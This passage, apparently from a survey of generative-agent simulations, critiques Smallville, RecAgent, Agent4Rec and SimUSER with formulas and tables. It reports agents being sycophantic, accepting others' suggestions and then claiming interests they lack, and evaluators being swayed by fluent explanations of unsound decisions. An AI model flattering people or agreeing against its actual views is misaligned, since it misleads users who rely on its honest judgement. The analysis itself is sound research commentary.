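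Other errors came from unwritten rules about places in the town. As agents learned about more places, some began having lunch in the bar, which the researchers had meant for evenings. The college dorm had a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while it was occupied because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people. A few entered shops after they had closed at 5 p.m. Park and colleagues suggest renaming the dorm bathroom a "one-person bathroom", which would probably work. But someone would then have to notice each unwritten rule and write it down, and generative agents were supposed to remove that kind of work.

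The agents were also too polite and agreeable. Mei ended conversations with her husband by telling him it had been good talking to him as always. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely refused, though neither matched her interests. Later, when asked about English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a chatbot follow requests and answer politely, caused this behavior.

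Memory can make this worse, because the software stores each polite conversation and can retrieve it later as evidence of what the agent likes. Klaus, a sociology student, told the interviewers that he was inspired by "local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature", which sounds more like his neighbours' interests. This is a small flaw in a game, but in a simulation of public opinion it could produce agreement that the real public would never reach, a danger Taillandier and colleagues also describe.

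### Why believable behaviour may still be wrong

The evaluators judged whether an answer suited a character whose life they had just watched. Klaus is fictional, so they could not compare his answers with a real person's. Larooij and Törnberg note that without such a comparison, it is unclear what the "correct" action for such an agent would be.

Five of the 12 guests invited to the party came, but two or nine would also have been believable. Someone who wanted to predict attendance at a real party would need to know which number is right. A judge watching replays can assess whether one absent guest has a sensible excuse, but not whether the share of absent guests is realistic.

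Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, class Smallville's rankings as heuristic validation, meaning that researchers use a resemblance in one setting to justify trusting the model in another, without any statistical guarantee that the resemblance carries over. They cite Cui and colleagues, who compared language models' results with those of 156 published studies in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where human participants had shown none. A researcher with only the simulated results would have had trouble telling the real effects from the spurious ones.

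Believability is a weaker test when agents are more fluent. Taillandier and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a language model and had to pick the human. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Taillandier and colleagues say evaluators may miss an unsound decision because the agent explains it so well. They propose calling this the "Fluency Fallacy", but have not measured how common it is. They suggest hiding the dialogue and having evaluators inspect only records of what agents did, such as where they went and how they voted. In Smallville, such a record would show a customer entering a closed shop, however good the customer's reason sounded.

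### Training the agents on single decisions

The interviews tested whole categories of memory, whereas *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual decisions inside a run. The researchers built SimPref, a tool based on Smallville's map and design, and wrote 30 social events for it. Each event had a host who knew almost everything about it and guests who knew only parts, so the agents had to talk to make it happen.

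Eight software engineers spent four weeks guiding two or three agents in each event. Whenever one of these agents had to rate a memory, reflect, plan, act or speak, GPT-4o produced three options. An engineer saw the same information the model was given and chose the best option or wrote a better one. The engineers judged competence, for example whether an action was feasible and helped the agent reach its goal. This produced 57,239 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output.

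GPT-4o also ranked its own options. Its top-ranked option matched the annotator's choice about half the time for reflections, but only 29.3 per cent of the time for importance ratings, below the 33 per cent expected by chance. Poor importance ratings could cause useful memories to be left out of the prompt.

Gao and colleagues then trained three small open models in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce the outputs that annotators had accepted. The second, direct preference optimization, compared each accepted output *y*⁺ with a rejected one *y*⁻. In its standard form, this method minimises

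loss = −log sigmoid( β [ log(π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an output, and π₀(*y*) is the probability it assigned before this stage. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the accepted output gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which Gao and colleagues set to 0.05, controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point.

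They tested the models on ten new events, each run three times for three simulated days. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored the agents' full histories from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three trained models, with two comparisons:

| Measure | Before training | After stage 1 | After both stages | GPT-5.2, untrained | Human-guided agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right place | 2.14 | 2.37 | 2.75 | 2.68 | 3.12 |
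| Right time | 2.11 | 2.75 | 2.56 | 2.97 | 3.07 |
| Fits role and goal | 2.28 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| Respects the event's constraints | 2.29 | 2.93 | 2.91 | 3.09 | 3.41 |
| Quality of interaction | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.71 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. The second helped with location but slightly worsened timing. After training, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card scored close to GPT-5.2 on several measures, which suggests that much of the bad behaviour came from poor small decisions and that training could correct it.

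Better importance ratings alone did little. When Gao and colleagues changed only the part that rates memories, scores changed by −0.17 to +0.22 points, with no consistent direction. One possible reason is that an agent can retrieve the right memory and still plan badly.

In one event, similar to her earlier party, Isabella was to host a coffee tasting, and the other agents had to find out when and where. Before training, Isabella invited nobody, another agent spread false details, and no one came. After training, she told people about the event, they passed the news on, and most participants attended. Gao and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but they also measured a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, and found a similar change. Its agents spent 8 per cent of their time coordinating the event before training and 36 per cent after. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their use of time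 and that of the human-guided agents, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 0.610 to 0.084.

This brings the agents closer to people only in a limited sense. The human benchmark comes from engineers who steered characters toward an assigned goal, mostly by choosing among lines that GPT-4o had written. Real people who plan to go to a coffee tasting do not spend a third of their waking hours organising it, and many forget to go. Such training makes agents more competent, which may be the opposite of what a realistic simulation needs. The evidence is also limited because only one annotator labelled each decision and other language models did the scoring.

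### Do longer prompts make retrieval unnecessary?

Smallville used a retrieval formula partly because the model's context window was short. Some models now accept a million or more tokens (words or parts of words), so the software could put a long record into every prompt instead of selecting from it.

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared the two approaches for chatbots that have to remember earlier conversations. GPT-5-mini answered questions from either the full history or 20 facts that a memory system retrieved. It got 92.9 per cent right with the full history and 57.7 per cent with the memory system on one test, and 82.4 and 49.0 per cent on another. On a third test, about users' habits and preferences, the gap was only seven points.

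This is weaker evidence against Smallville's method than it seems. In the second test, the memory system reduced each history from about 101,600 tokens to 2,900 tokens of extracted facts before anyone asked a question. Smallville keeps every observation and selects from them only when an agent needs something. The advantage of a full history also depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored 48.2 per cent on the second test with the full history, about the same as GPT-5-mini with the memory system.

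Long prompts also cost more. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the memory system became cheaper than including the full history in the prompt after about ten questions, even with a 90 per cent discount for text the model had recently processed. Each of a town's many generative agents calls the model far more than ten times a day.

Surveys of the wider research reach similar conclusions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that long prompts are generally more accurate than retrieval but much more expensive, and that retrieval still works better for dialogue, which makes up most of the interaction between Smallville's agents. Models also tend to underuse the information in a long prompt, so larger context windows "only postpone the problem" (*MEMENTO*, 2026).

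A third option is to keep everything and let the model search it. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a system that writes an agent's whole history to a plain-text log, which the model can search for words and patterns. The system scored 95 to 97 per cent on the ContextBench test, where methods that discard information reached at most 21 per cent. The log is much like Smallville's memory stream, but it needs no embeddings or importance ratings. This suggests that Park and colleagues were right to store everything, and that their formula for choosing among memories is the part most likely to be replaced.

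Agents score higher on all of these tests by remembering more, which suits an assistant but not necessarily a simulated person. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model could repeat 20, even when told to imitate a human participant. Putting a whole life into the prompt could therefore make an agent less like a person, because it would remember trivial details that a person would forget.

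Wang and colleagues got closer to human scores by making the model condense what it read into four short notes and answer from those alone. But the models still forgot differently from people. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for models with the four notes, often because the models had lost the rest of the list. Tom's forgetfulness in Smallville was similarly odd, because few people would remember what they meant to discuss at a party while doubting that there was one.

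## RecAgent: agents that watch films, chat and post

In *RecAgent*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) moved generative agents from a town to a website. Their agents watch films on a service with a recommender system and discuss them on a social network. The first version appeared in June 2023, two months after Smallville, and had 25 agents. The second, in September, could run up to 1,000. A third, in February 2024, added two experiments on social behaviour.

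Researchers usually study recommender systems with records of what real users clicked. These records are expensive to collect and leave out most of the reasons for a click. Someone may watch a film because a friend mentioned it, but the log records only the viewing. Older simulators such as Google's RecSim produce clicks cheaply, but they represent a person's taste with simple mathematical functions. Wang and colleagues hoped that a language model could do better. They also expected a film site to be easier to simulate than a town, because they could leave out daily routines such as eating breakfast and brushing teeth.

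### Six acts and no daily plan

Each agent can take six main actions. On the film site, it can search for a title, browse the films on offer, click on one to watch it, or go to the next page. On the social network, it can chat with one friend or send a post to all its friends.

The software offers these acts as menus. In the first prompt, the model chooses among the film site, the social network and doing nothing. If it picks the film site, the next prompt lists five films and the possible acts. The model must begin its answer with a code word for the act, so ordinary software can carry it out without the extra calls that Smallville needed to find a place for each action. After a film, the model writes a line about how the agent felt, which the software stores in memory. In one log, an agent named Olivia is offered *Surf Nazis Must Die* and four other films. She searches for *The Lion King*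 instead, and watches it along with two versions of *The Jungle Book*.

The films come from MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings, which has no films made after 2000. The language model's training data covers many later films, and the agents often recommend *Inception* and *Interstellar* to each other. When an agent named David Miller searches for *Interstellar*, the site returns *Supernova*, *Space Cowboys* and three other older films, so he searches for *Inception*, which the site doesn't have either. In such cases an agent can't watch what a friend recommends, although the influence of friends' advice was one of the things Wang and colleagues most wanted to simulate.

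RecAgent has no daily plans. Time passes in rounds, and some agents act more often than others. Wang and colleagues draw each agent's activity level *x* from a Pareto distribution, which has the density

p(*x*) = α *x*ₘᵢₙ^α / *x*^(α+1)

Here *x*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest activity level, and α controls how quickly the number of agents falls as activity rises. The share of agents with an activity level of at least *x* is (*x*ₘᵢₙ / *x*)^α. If α is 2, for example, a quarter of the agents are at least twice as active as the minimum, and one in a hundred is at least ten times as active. Wang and colleagues fitted this curve to four real datasets, covering films, beauty products, books and video games, and found that it could reproduce their long tails of activity.

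The distribution sets how often an agent acts but gives it no reason to act at a particular time. Wang and colleagues mention a father who watches cartoons only to keep his son company, which their agents cannot do. To address this, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) brought back daily schedules in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*. Their system, ContextSim, divides an agent's day into half-hour slots with activities and places. It also works out when the agent would want a recommendation and what its mood, budget and purpose would be.

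RecAgent also generates conversations differently from Smallville, where the model wrote one line at a time from the speaker's own memories. To save calls, RecAgent has the model write a whole conversation at once from a prompt containing both agents' profiles and recent memories. The model can therefore use David Miller's memories when it writes David Smith's lines, which probably makes it easier for the two to agree. In one example, they praise the same science-fiction films and plan a movie marathon with other enthusiasts, although none of the six acts would allow them to hold it.

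### Profiles

An agent's profile gives its name, age, gender, occupation, personality traits, film interests and friends. One agent, David Miller, is a 39-year-old writer, fun-loving and patient, who likes action, science fiction and classic films. The profile also assigns one or more of five behaviour types. Watchers choose films and give feedback on them, explorers search for films they have heard of, and critics have high standards for both the films and the recommender. Chatters like private conversations, and posters like to share their views publicly.

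Researchers can write the agents' profiles by hand, have ChatGPT generate them, or derive them from data on real users. Writing by hand gives the most control but is slow. ChatGPT can produce hundreds of profiles, but they don't describe real people. Only the third method bases an agent on a real person whose later choices researchers can check. The profiles and friendships that come with the software are invented.

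An agent's profile strongly affects what it says. Wang and colleagues ran the simulation for five rounds, then continued it in two copies, giving David Smith new traits and interests in one of them. The original David, who liked science fiction, recommended *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. The altered David, a cautious introvert who liked family films, recommended *Miracle on 34th Street* and explained that its gentle atmosphere might suit his "cautious and introverted nature". The new profile changed his recommendation as intended, but the explanation was unnatural, since few people would cite their own personality traits when recommending a film.

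### A memory that forgets

RecAgent's memory has three stages, based on a theory of human memory that the psychologists Atkinson and Shiffrin published in 1968. Unlike Smallville's agents, which never delete a memory, RecAgent's agents can forget memories in the last stage.

In the first stage, sensory memory, the language model compresses what the agent has just observed into a sentence and scores its importance. For example, it reduces the long conversation between the two Davids to one sentence about their shared taste in films and their plan for a movie night.

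The sentence then enters short-term memory, where the software compares its embedding with those of earlier records. If the sentence resembles an earlier record, it strengthens that record. After *K* repetitions, where the researcher sets *K*, the model writes a general insight based on the record and those that strengthened it. Both the record and the insight then move to long-term memory. In one example, three other memories mention David Miller's interest in *Interstellar* and *Inception*, and the model concludes that he is "a curious and open-minded individual" who seeks out recommendations and discussions about such films.

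Repetition therefore matters more than in Smallville, where a single break-up could rank highly on its importance score alone. This suits advertising and word of mouth, which often work by repetition, better than one-off events such as a film that changes someone's taste in a single evening.

Long-term memory uses retrieval and reflection much as Smallville does. It also gives each memory a probability of being forgotten:

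*g* = 1 − ((*s* + *r*) / 2) × max(*r*^β, δ)

Here *s* is the memory's importance and *r* its recency, both between 0 and 1. The exponent β is greater than 1, so the chance of keeping a memory falls quickly as it ages. The constant δ, between 0 and 1, stops that factor from falling to zero.

As an invented example, set β to 2 and δ to 0.2, and compare a recent trivial memory with an old important one.

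| Memory | *s* | *r* | (*s* + *r*) / 2 | max(*r*², 0.2) | Chance of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a page of films this morning | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 55% |
| Seeing a favourite film long ago | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 90% |

The agent is much more likely to forget the favourite film. Recency enters the formula twice and importance only once, so age counts for more. This holds for other settings too, because as *r* approaches 0, the chance of keeping even a memory of the highest importance falls to δ/2, which is always less than a half. People also forget most old events, but they tend to keep the important ones, which the formula does little to protect.

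Forgetting can still be useful in a simulation of taste, because an agent that remembers every film it liked may never change its tastes. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of agent-based recommender systems, mentions varying a simulated user's rate of forgetting as a way to model drifting interests.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent's output with a person's in 20 cases for each memory stage. Annotators judged the two without knowing which was which. They preferred the agent's summaries of raw observations 93 per cent of the time and its short-term insights 60 per cent of the time. For long-term reflections, they preferred the person's version slightly more often, at 42 per cent to the agent's 37.

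In a second test, three annotators scored the memories that the software retrieved for 15 actions. The full design scored 4.09 out of 5 for relevance. The score fell to 3.63 without reflection, 3.75 without long-term memory and 4.02 without short-term memory. Removing long-term memory also slightly raised the score for how informative the memories were, from 4.42 to 4.55. With only 15 actions, only the larger differences deserve much weight.

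### Do the agents choose the right films?

To test the agents against real choices, Wang and colleagues took 20 users from MovieLens-1M and hid the last one or three films each had rated. They built an agent from the rest of each user's history and had it pick the hidden films out of a mixed list. The agents did about 68 per cent better on average than the best older method, and 8 per cent worse than humans.

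The older methods were weak baselines. Over the four versions of the task, RecSim found 31 per cent of the hidden films, and random guessing would have found 27 per cent. The human choosers were three recruits who saw a MovieLens user's viewing history and guessed what that user had watched next, so the agents came close to the accuracy of strangers' guesses.

Twenty users are too few to measure the size of these gaps. With one hidden film among six, the agents found it for 11 users and RecSim for five. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 11 out of 20 is about 34 to 74 per cent. The agents probably did better than guessing, which would succeed for only three or four users. But a gap of 8 per cent between the agents and human choosers amounts to only about one user in this test.

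The next test used sequences of choices. A recommender offered each agent five films at a time, and the agent chose one from each set until it had a list of five or ten. Three annotators saw a user's earlier films and compared two continuations, each from RecAgent, RecSim or the user's real history. The table shows how often they preferred each side, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Lists of 5 films | Lists of 10 films |
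|---|---|---|
| RecAgent against RecSim | 47% to 35% | 62% to 32% |
| RecAgent against the real history | 42% to 42% | 63% to 37% |
| RecSim against the real history | 38% to 35% | 48% to 37% |

Annotators preferred RecAgent's longer lists to the real ones, which Wang and colleagues count as a success. But the real lists record what the users went on to watch, so no simulator can be more accurate. Annotators even preferred RecSim's lists to the real ones, though RecSim had done little better than guessing in the first test. They were judging whether a list fitted the user's earlier films, and real people often watch things that do not fit. The lists they found more believable were therefore not more accurate, and an agent designed to please them would be more consistent than real people are.

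Believability also did not hold up well over longer runs. After 15 rounds, the agents' behaviour scored below 4 out of 5.

A rival group, Bougie and Watanabe (2025), later ran a larger test in *SimUSER*. They gave each of 1,000 agents 20 films and asked it which ones its human counterpart had seen. When the person had seen half the films, RecAgent was right 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It also predicted star ratings poorly, with a typical error (root mean square) of 1.10 on a five-point scale. That was only a little better than the 1.21 of matrix factorisation, a standard method that predicts ratings from patterns across users without a language model.

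Bougie and Watanabe also report that RecAgent's accuracy fell to 51 per cent when three-quarters of the films were unseen and to 48 per cent when nine-tenths were. The 48 per cent figure is inconsistent with their other results for the same test, in which RecAgent found 22 per cent of the seen films and 75 per cent of its picks were correct. With only two seen films in 20, those results would imply an accuracy of about 91 per cent. The even split is therefore the safest result to use, though Bougie and Watanabe were promoting their own system, which scored 79 per cent on it. ContextSim's 2026 evaluation, which Bougie also led, repeats the same figures for RecAgent, so it does not confirm them independently. It adds a GPT-4o rating of about 3 out of 5 for RecAgent's human-likeness.

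Another problem with all the tests on MovieLens is that the models may already have seen the answers. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (2025) examined whether GPT and Llama models can reproduce the dataset's films, user profiles and ratings. It found memorisation in both families, according to *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026). Memorisation could have inflated RecAgent's score with 20 users, but it cannot have helped much in the larger test, where the agents barely beat guessing.

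### The information cocoon

Wang and colleagues next used the agents to study two social effects. The first is the information cocoon, in which a recommender system learns what people like, offers them more of it, and gradually narrows what they see. They ran 50 agents for 50 rounds and measured the variety of the recommendations by their entropy. In its usual form, entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

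where *p*ᵢ is the share of recommendations that belong to category *i*. It is highest when every category has the same share, and zero when everything comes from one category.

Entropy fell by about 8.5 per cent over the run, so most of the original variety remained. For a user whose recommendations had been spread evenly over eight genres, a fall of that size is like going down to 6.7.

Wang and colleagues then tried two remedies, mixing random films into the recommendations and giving agents friends with different tastes. Both raised the entropy but made the agents somewhat less satisfied.

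The direction of these results is plausible, but it follows largely from how the simulation works. An agent's profile lists its favourite genres, and the agent tends to click on films that match. A recommender that learns from those clicks will offer similar films, while random recommendations will be more varied and match the profile less often. A simulated user with one rule, "choose the film closest to my favourite genre", should produce much the same pattern. Schelling's stars and zeros separated without any language model, and comparing RecAgent's agents with ones that simple would show what the language model adds.

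The size of the effect is much less certain. The 50 agents are not independent, because they learn from one another and their clicks train the same recommender. To find out how much the 8.5 per cent depends on chance, a researcher would have to repeat the run many times with different agents. Wang and colleagues put the cost of ten agents at about $0.25 a round, so a run with 50 agents and 50 rounds would cost roughly $60, and 20 runs about $1,250. Time was a bigger obstacle than money in 2023. With a single access key to the model, a round took under four minutes for ten agents but 1.9 hours for 100.

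Repeated runs would still measure only how simulated users behave. The cocoon study lasted 50 rounds, and the agents' believability had dropped below 4 out of 5 by round 15, so much of the narrowing may have happened while their behaviour was becoming less lifelike. The drop in satisfaction is also the language model's estimate, so a film service could not use it to decide how many random films its customers would put up with.

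### Conformity

The second experiment looked at conformity, the tendency to adjust one's opinions to match other people's. As the agents rated and discussed films, their scores converged on 6 and 7. Wang and colleagues interpret this as social influence.

The same pattern of similar scores could appear even if the agents never influenced each other. Agents as polite as Smallville's might give almost any film a 6 or 7. Bougie and Watanabe had to tell some of their agents to be picky, because language models lean towards positive opinions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 people playing the same roles, in which the simulated users were "excessively cooperative, stylistically uniform".

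RecAgent's design also encourages the agents to conform. The model writes both sides of a conversation at once, and the film site's menu suggests that an agent might want to search for a film it has heard about on social media. If agents then watch and praise what their friends praised, some of that conformity comes from the instructions.

To help separate these explanations, a control group of agents could rate the same films over the same number of rounds without contact. If their scores also drifted to 6 and 7, the cause would be the model, not the conversations. Another group could hear from friends who all hated a film that most agents liked. Social influence should then lower the scores, while politeness would keep them near 6 or 7. Even a few dozen agents could show a difference that large if the researchers repeated the runs.

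MovieLens records ratings but not who talked to whom, so comparing the result with real people would require other data. Four months after RecAgent's first version, *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023) introduced Agent4Rec, which left out chatting and posting to focus on how simulated users respond to a recommender system.

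## Agent4Rec: a thousand agents judging film recommendations

Agent4Rec's agents do little except look at recommendations. The software shows an agent a page of four films. The agent chooses which to watch, rates them, and then asks for the next page or leaves. An Zhang and colleagues, who describe the system in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, wanted a cheap substitute for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of its recommender to separate groups of real users. Such tests cost money and can annoy customers. The usual alternative is to score a recommender on old viewing records, but these scores often fail to predict how people will respond.

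Each of the 1,000 agents runs on gpt-3.5-turbo and represents one real user from MovieLens-1M, the dataset that RecAgent also used. Zhang and colleagues built two more populations from records of games on Steam and books on Amazon.

### A profile from a real record

To describe a user's tastes, the software picks 25 films at random from the user's history. Films rated 3 or higher count as likes and the rest as dislikes, and ChatGPT summarises the pattern in words. The profile leaves out name, age, gender and occupation, partly for privacy and partly because Zhang and colleagues think a viewing record is enough to infer taste.

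Three numbers then describe the user's habits. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the user has rated film *i* and 0 otherwise, *r*ᵢ the user's rating, and *R*ᵢ the film's average rating from everyone.

activity = Σ *y*ᵢ

conformity = Σ *y*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ)² / Σ *y*ᵢ

diversity = number of different genres among the films with *y*ᵢ = 1

Activity is the number of films the user has rated. Conformity is the average squared gap between the user's ratings and each film's average rating, so, despite the name, a high score means that the user disagrees with others. If three films each average 4 and a user rates them 5, 2 and 4, the user's conformity score is (1 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 1.67. Diversity is the number of genres the user has tried. A genre tried once counts as much as one watched every week, and a busy user will soon have tried most of them. Diversity made little difference to how the agents behaved, which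 Zhang and colleagues attribute to the overlap between MovieLens genres.

The software sorts users into three groups on each trait, and every agent in a group gets the same description. One agent, apparently from the low-activity group, called itself an "Occasional Viewer" and said that such people "only seek out movies that strictly align with" their taste. So a label for how much someone watches also seems to affect how choosy the agent is.

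Films also have profiles, with an average rating, a measure of popularity, a genre and a short summary. The model writes the genre and summary from the title alone, and the software drops any film whose genre the model gets wrong. This reduces the risk that agents invent a plot, but it leaves only films that were in the model's training data, whereas a real service also has to recommend new and obscure ones.

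### Satisfaction and fatigue

Agent4Rec divides memory into two kinds. Factual memory records which films the recommender offered, which ones the agent watched and how it rated them. Emotional memory records the agent's levels of satisfaction and fatigue. The software stores both kinds as sentences and as embeddings.

Reflection also serves a different purpose than in Smallville, where agents used it to draw general conclusions from observations. Agent4Rec uses it after a set number of actions to assess an agent's satisfaction with the recommendations and its fatigue. At the end of each page, the software retrieves the agent's earlier satisfaction and prompts the model for the agent's current satisfaction and fatigue. The model uses these and the activity label to determine whether the agent continues. Every agent must leave after five pages, or 20 films.

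The model writes how tired such a person would plausibly be. Agent4Rec has no fatigue counter like the hunger level in The Sims.

When an agent leaves, it rates the recommender from 1 to 10 and explains why. One agent gave it a 6 and complained that it kept suggesting popular classics to someone who enjoys obscure films. Such comments are easy to read and might give a designer ideas, but they come from the same model that made the agent's choices.

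### Can the agents recognise their own films?

In the taste test, each agent saw 20 items and had to pick out those its human counterpart had interacted with. None of these had gone into the profile. Zhang and colleagues varied how many of the 20 were genuine. These are the results for films:

| Films the user had seen | Accuracy | Seen films accepted (recall) | Accepted films that were seen (precision) |
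|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 69% | 75% | 69% |
| 5 of 20 | 67% | 76% | 46% |
| 2 of 20 | 62% | 78% | 21% |

Across films, games and books, accuracy stayed between 60 and 72 per cent. In the bottom row, an agent that rejected every film would be 90 per cent accurate, so precision is more informative there. It shows that about four in five of the films the agents accepted were ones the user had never rated.

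Zhang and colleagues say the agents tend to pick a set number of items whatever the list contains, and attribute this to hallucination. The accuracy and recall figures imply that the average agent accepted about 11 films when the list included ten seen films, and still accepted about nine when it included only two. They also imply that agents accepted 36 per cent of the unseen films in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. These rates explain most of the fall in precision more simply, because any agent that accepts three-quarters of the seen films and over a third of the others will lose precision as seen films become rarer, even without aiming for a particular number.

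The test may also slightly understate the agents' accuracy, because it counts a pick as wrong if the user hadn't seen the film, even if they would have enjoyed it.

Another problem is that the agents hardly ever rate a film 1 or 2, although their most common rating is 4, as it is among real users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's prior knowledge lets the agents identify and avoid bad films, whereas people often find out a film is bad only by watching it. In Agent4Rec, a bad recommendation therefore tends to end in a skipped film, and the simulation largely misses the disappointment of watching a bad one.

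### Five recommenders compared

Zhang and colleagues next had the agents try five recommenders. One offered random films and another offered the most popular ones. The other three learned from patterns across many users: matrix factorisation, a neural network called MultVAE, and LightGCN, which passes information along a network linking users to the films they have watched.

| Recommender | Films watched | Films liked | Last page visited | Satisfaction (1–10) |
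|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.2% | 3.30 | 2.99 | 2.93 |
| Most popular | 39.8% | 4.45 | 3.01 | 3.42 |
| Matrix factorisation | 48.8% | 6.07 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| MultVAE | 49.5% | 5.69 | 3.10 | 3.75 |
| LightGCN | 50.2% | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.85 |

The agents preferred the three learned methods, as real users generally do. The order of those three is much less certain, because their satisfaction scores are within 0.1 of each other and matrix factorisation beats LightGCN on likes and pages.

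The strangest results in the table are the pages on which agents left. Emotional memory and reflection are there largely to determine when an agent leaves, yet agents left LightGCN on almost the same page as random films. Dissatisfied agents gave lower scores but didn't leave noticeably sooner, which would be a serious flaw for a company that cares about how long people stay.

A retraining experiment gives somewhat better evidence because it tests the recommenders on real users' records. Zhang and colleagues added the films that agents had watched to the training data and measured recall, the share of a user's held-out films that appear in the recommender's top 20. Recall rose from 0.1506 to 0.1570 for matrix factorisation, but only from 0.1757 to 0.1765 for LightGCN. Adding the films that agents had skipped lowered LightGCN's recall to 0.1729, so the agents' choices carried some information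 about real tastes. But for matrix factorisation, even the skipped films raised recall to 0.1523, so about a quarter of the gain did not depend on the agents choosing well.

The agents also reproduced the filter bubble, the narrowing of recommendations that the RecAgent team called an information cocoon. Over four rounds, with the matrix factorisation model retrained after each, the recommended films covered fewer genres and the leading genre took a larger share. Like the RecAgent study, this one did not compare its agents with a simpler simulated user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) studies a similar loop with agents whose profiles change as they reflect on their choices. Those agents must select one item in every cycle, so they cannot respond to a monotonous list by leaving.

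Finally, Zhang and colleagues analyzed the simulated ratings with an algorithm that infers causes from data. They found that a film's quality had the largest effect on its rating and that its popularity had a small one. Since both are in the film's profile, the algorithm may have detected little more than the model's use of that information.

### Does the right ranking make the agents realistic?

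A simulated user can rank these recommenders correctly just by preferring films that resemble its profile. The profile and the recommender's model of the user both come from the same viewing history, so such an agent will like a recommender that looks for similar films better than one that chooses at random. The ranking is a useful check for serious errors, but a crude rule about favourite genres would probably pass it too.

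A more demanding test is to change something that should not affect satisfaction. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the activity label, which should determine how long an agent browses but not what it likes. They relabelled low-activity agents as highly active and kept everything else the same. They also varied the list of 20 films, mixing those that a recommender had ranked highest for the user with those it had ranked lowest. The table gives Agent4Rec's satisfaction scores, with the number of pages in brackets.

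| Share of well-matched films | Low-activity label | High-activity label |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 3.18 (1.0) | 7.44 (3.1) |
| One-quarter | 3.15 (1.0) | 6.99 (4.1) |
| One-tenth | 3.06 (1.0) | 6.51 (3.9) |

Changing only the activity label from low to high raised agents' satisfaction by 4.26 points. Replacing most of the good films with bad ones lowered it by 0.12 points for low-activity agents and 0.93 for high-activity ones. Among real users in MovieLens, by contrast, more active users give lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37.

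Satisfaction still falls from top to bottom in both columns. Agent4Rec can therefore rank recommenders correctly if it uses the same agents for each, even though the scores themselves mean little. Page counts are less reliable, because the highly active agents browsed further when the films were worse. A company that measured success by pages viewed would have chosen a worse list of films.

Kim and colleagues fixed this by moving part of the decision about when to leave from the language model to a rule in ordinary code. Their software uses the user's history to calculate how well a typical session matches the user's five favourite categories, then labels each new page as above, near or below that standard. Two poor pages in a row end the visit, whatever the activity label.

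They then retrained a recommender on Agent4Rec's choices and tested it on real held-out data, using a score that is higher when the right item ranks nearer the top. With low-activity agents, the rule raised the score from 0.282 to 0.305. With high-activity agents, whose endless browsing was the more obvious fault, the rule made almost no difference (0.2945 against 0.2950).

### SimUSER: richer profiles and real A/B tests

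SimUSER, which did better than RecAgent in the comparison described earlier, restores the personal details that Agent4Rec removed. The model generates five personas per user, each with an age, an occupation and personality traits. It then plays each persona and rates samples from the user's history and from other people's histories. The software keeps the persona whose ratings most clearly favor the user's own history. It also labels the agent as not picky, moderately picky or extremely picky, based on the user's average rating.

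In SimUSER, Bougie and Watanabe also changed the agents' memory and perception. An agent can look up how people rated similar films in a graph of users, films and ratings, and captions describe each film's poster. Before an agent acts, the model has to reconsider the decision, for example by working out what would happen if the agent left now. SimUSER's typical error in predicting star ratings was 0.50, compared with 0.76 for Agent4Rec.

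In the taste test where the user had actually seen two of the 20 films, SimUSER's accuracy was 68 per cent, well below the 90 per cent it would have scored by rejecting every film. The published table seems to have its precision and recall headings swapped, since it lists Agent4Rec's recall as precision. A swap would also explain why RecAgent's 48 per cent accuracy looked inconsistent with its other scores. If the headings are switched back, RecAgent accepted three-quarters of the seen films and a great many unseen ones.

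The best evidence for SimUSER comes from a food recommendation service. Bougie and Watanabe compared estimates of how many pages people would visit with the results of 55 real A/B tests, and SimUSER's estimates correlated better with the results than Agent4Rec's or RecAgent's. They then used SimUSER to choose settings for the recommender. They report 3.87 pages per visit online, against 3.26 for settings chosen by a standard offline score and 3.21 for the original system. Simulated users should be tested this way, though the data are private and the result comes from SimUSER's own developers. Kim and colleagues later found that SimUSER's satisfaction score also rises from 4.85 to 7.12 when only the activity label changes, so it may have to be recalibrated for a service with a different mix of users.

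### Memories that keep interests apart

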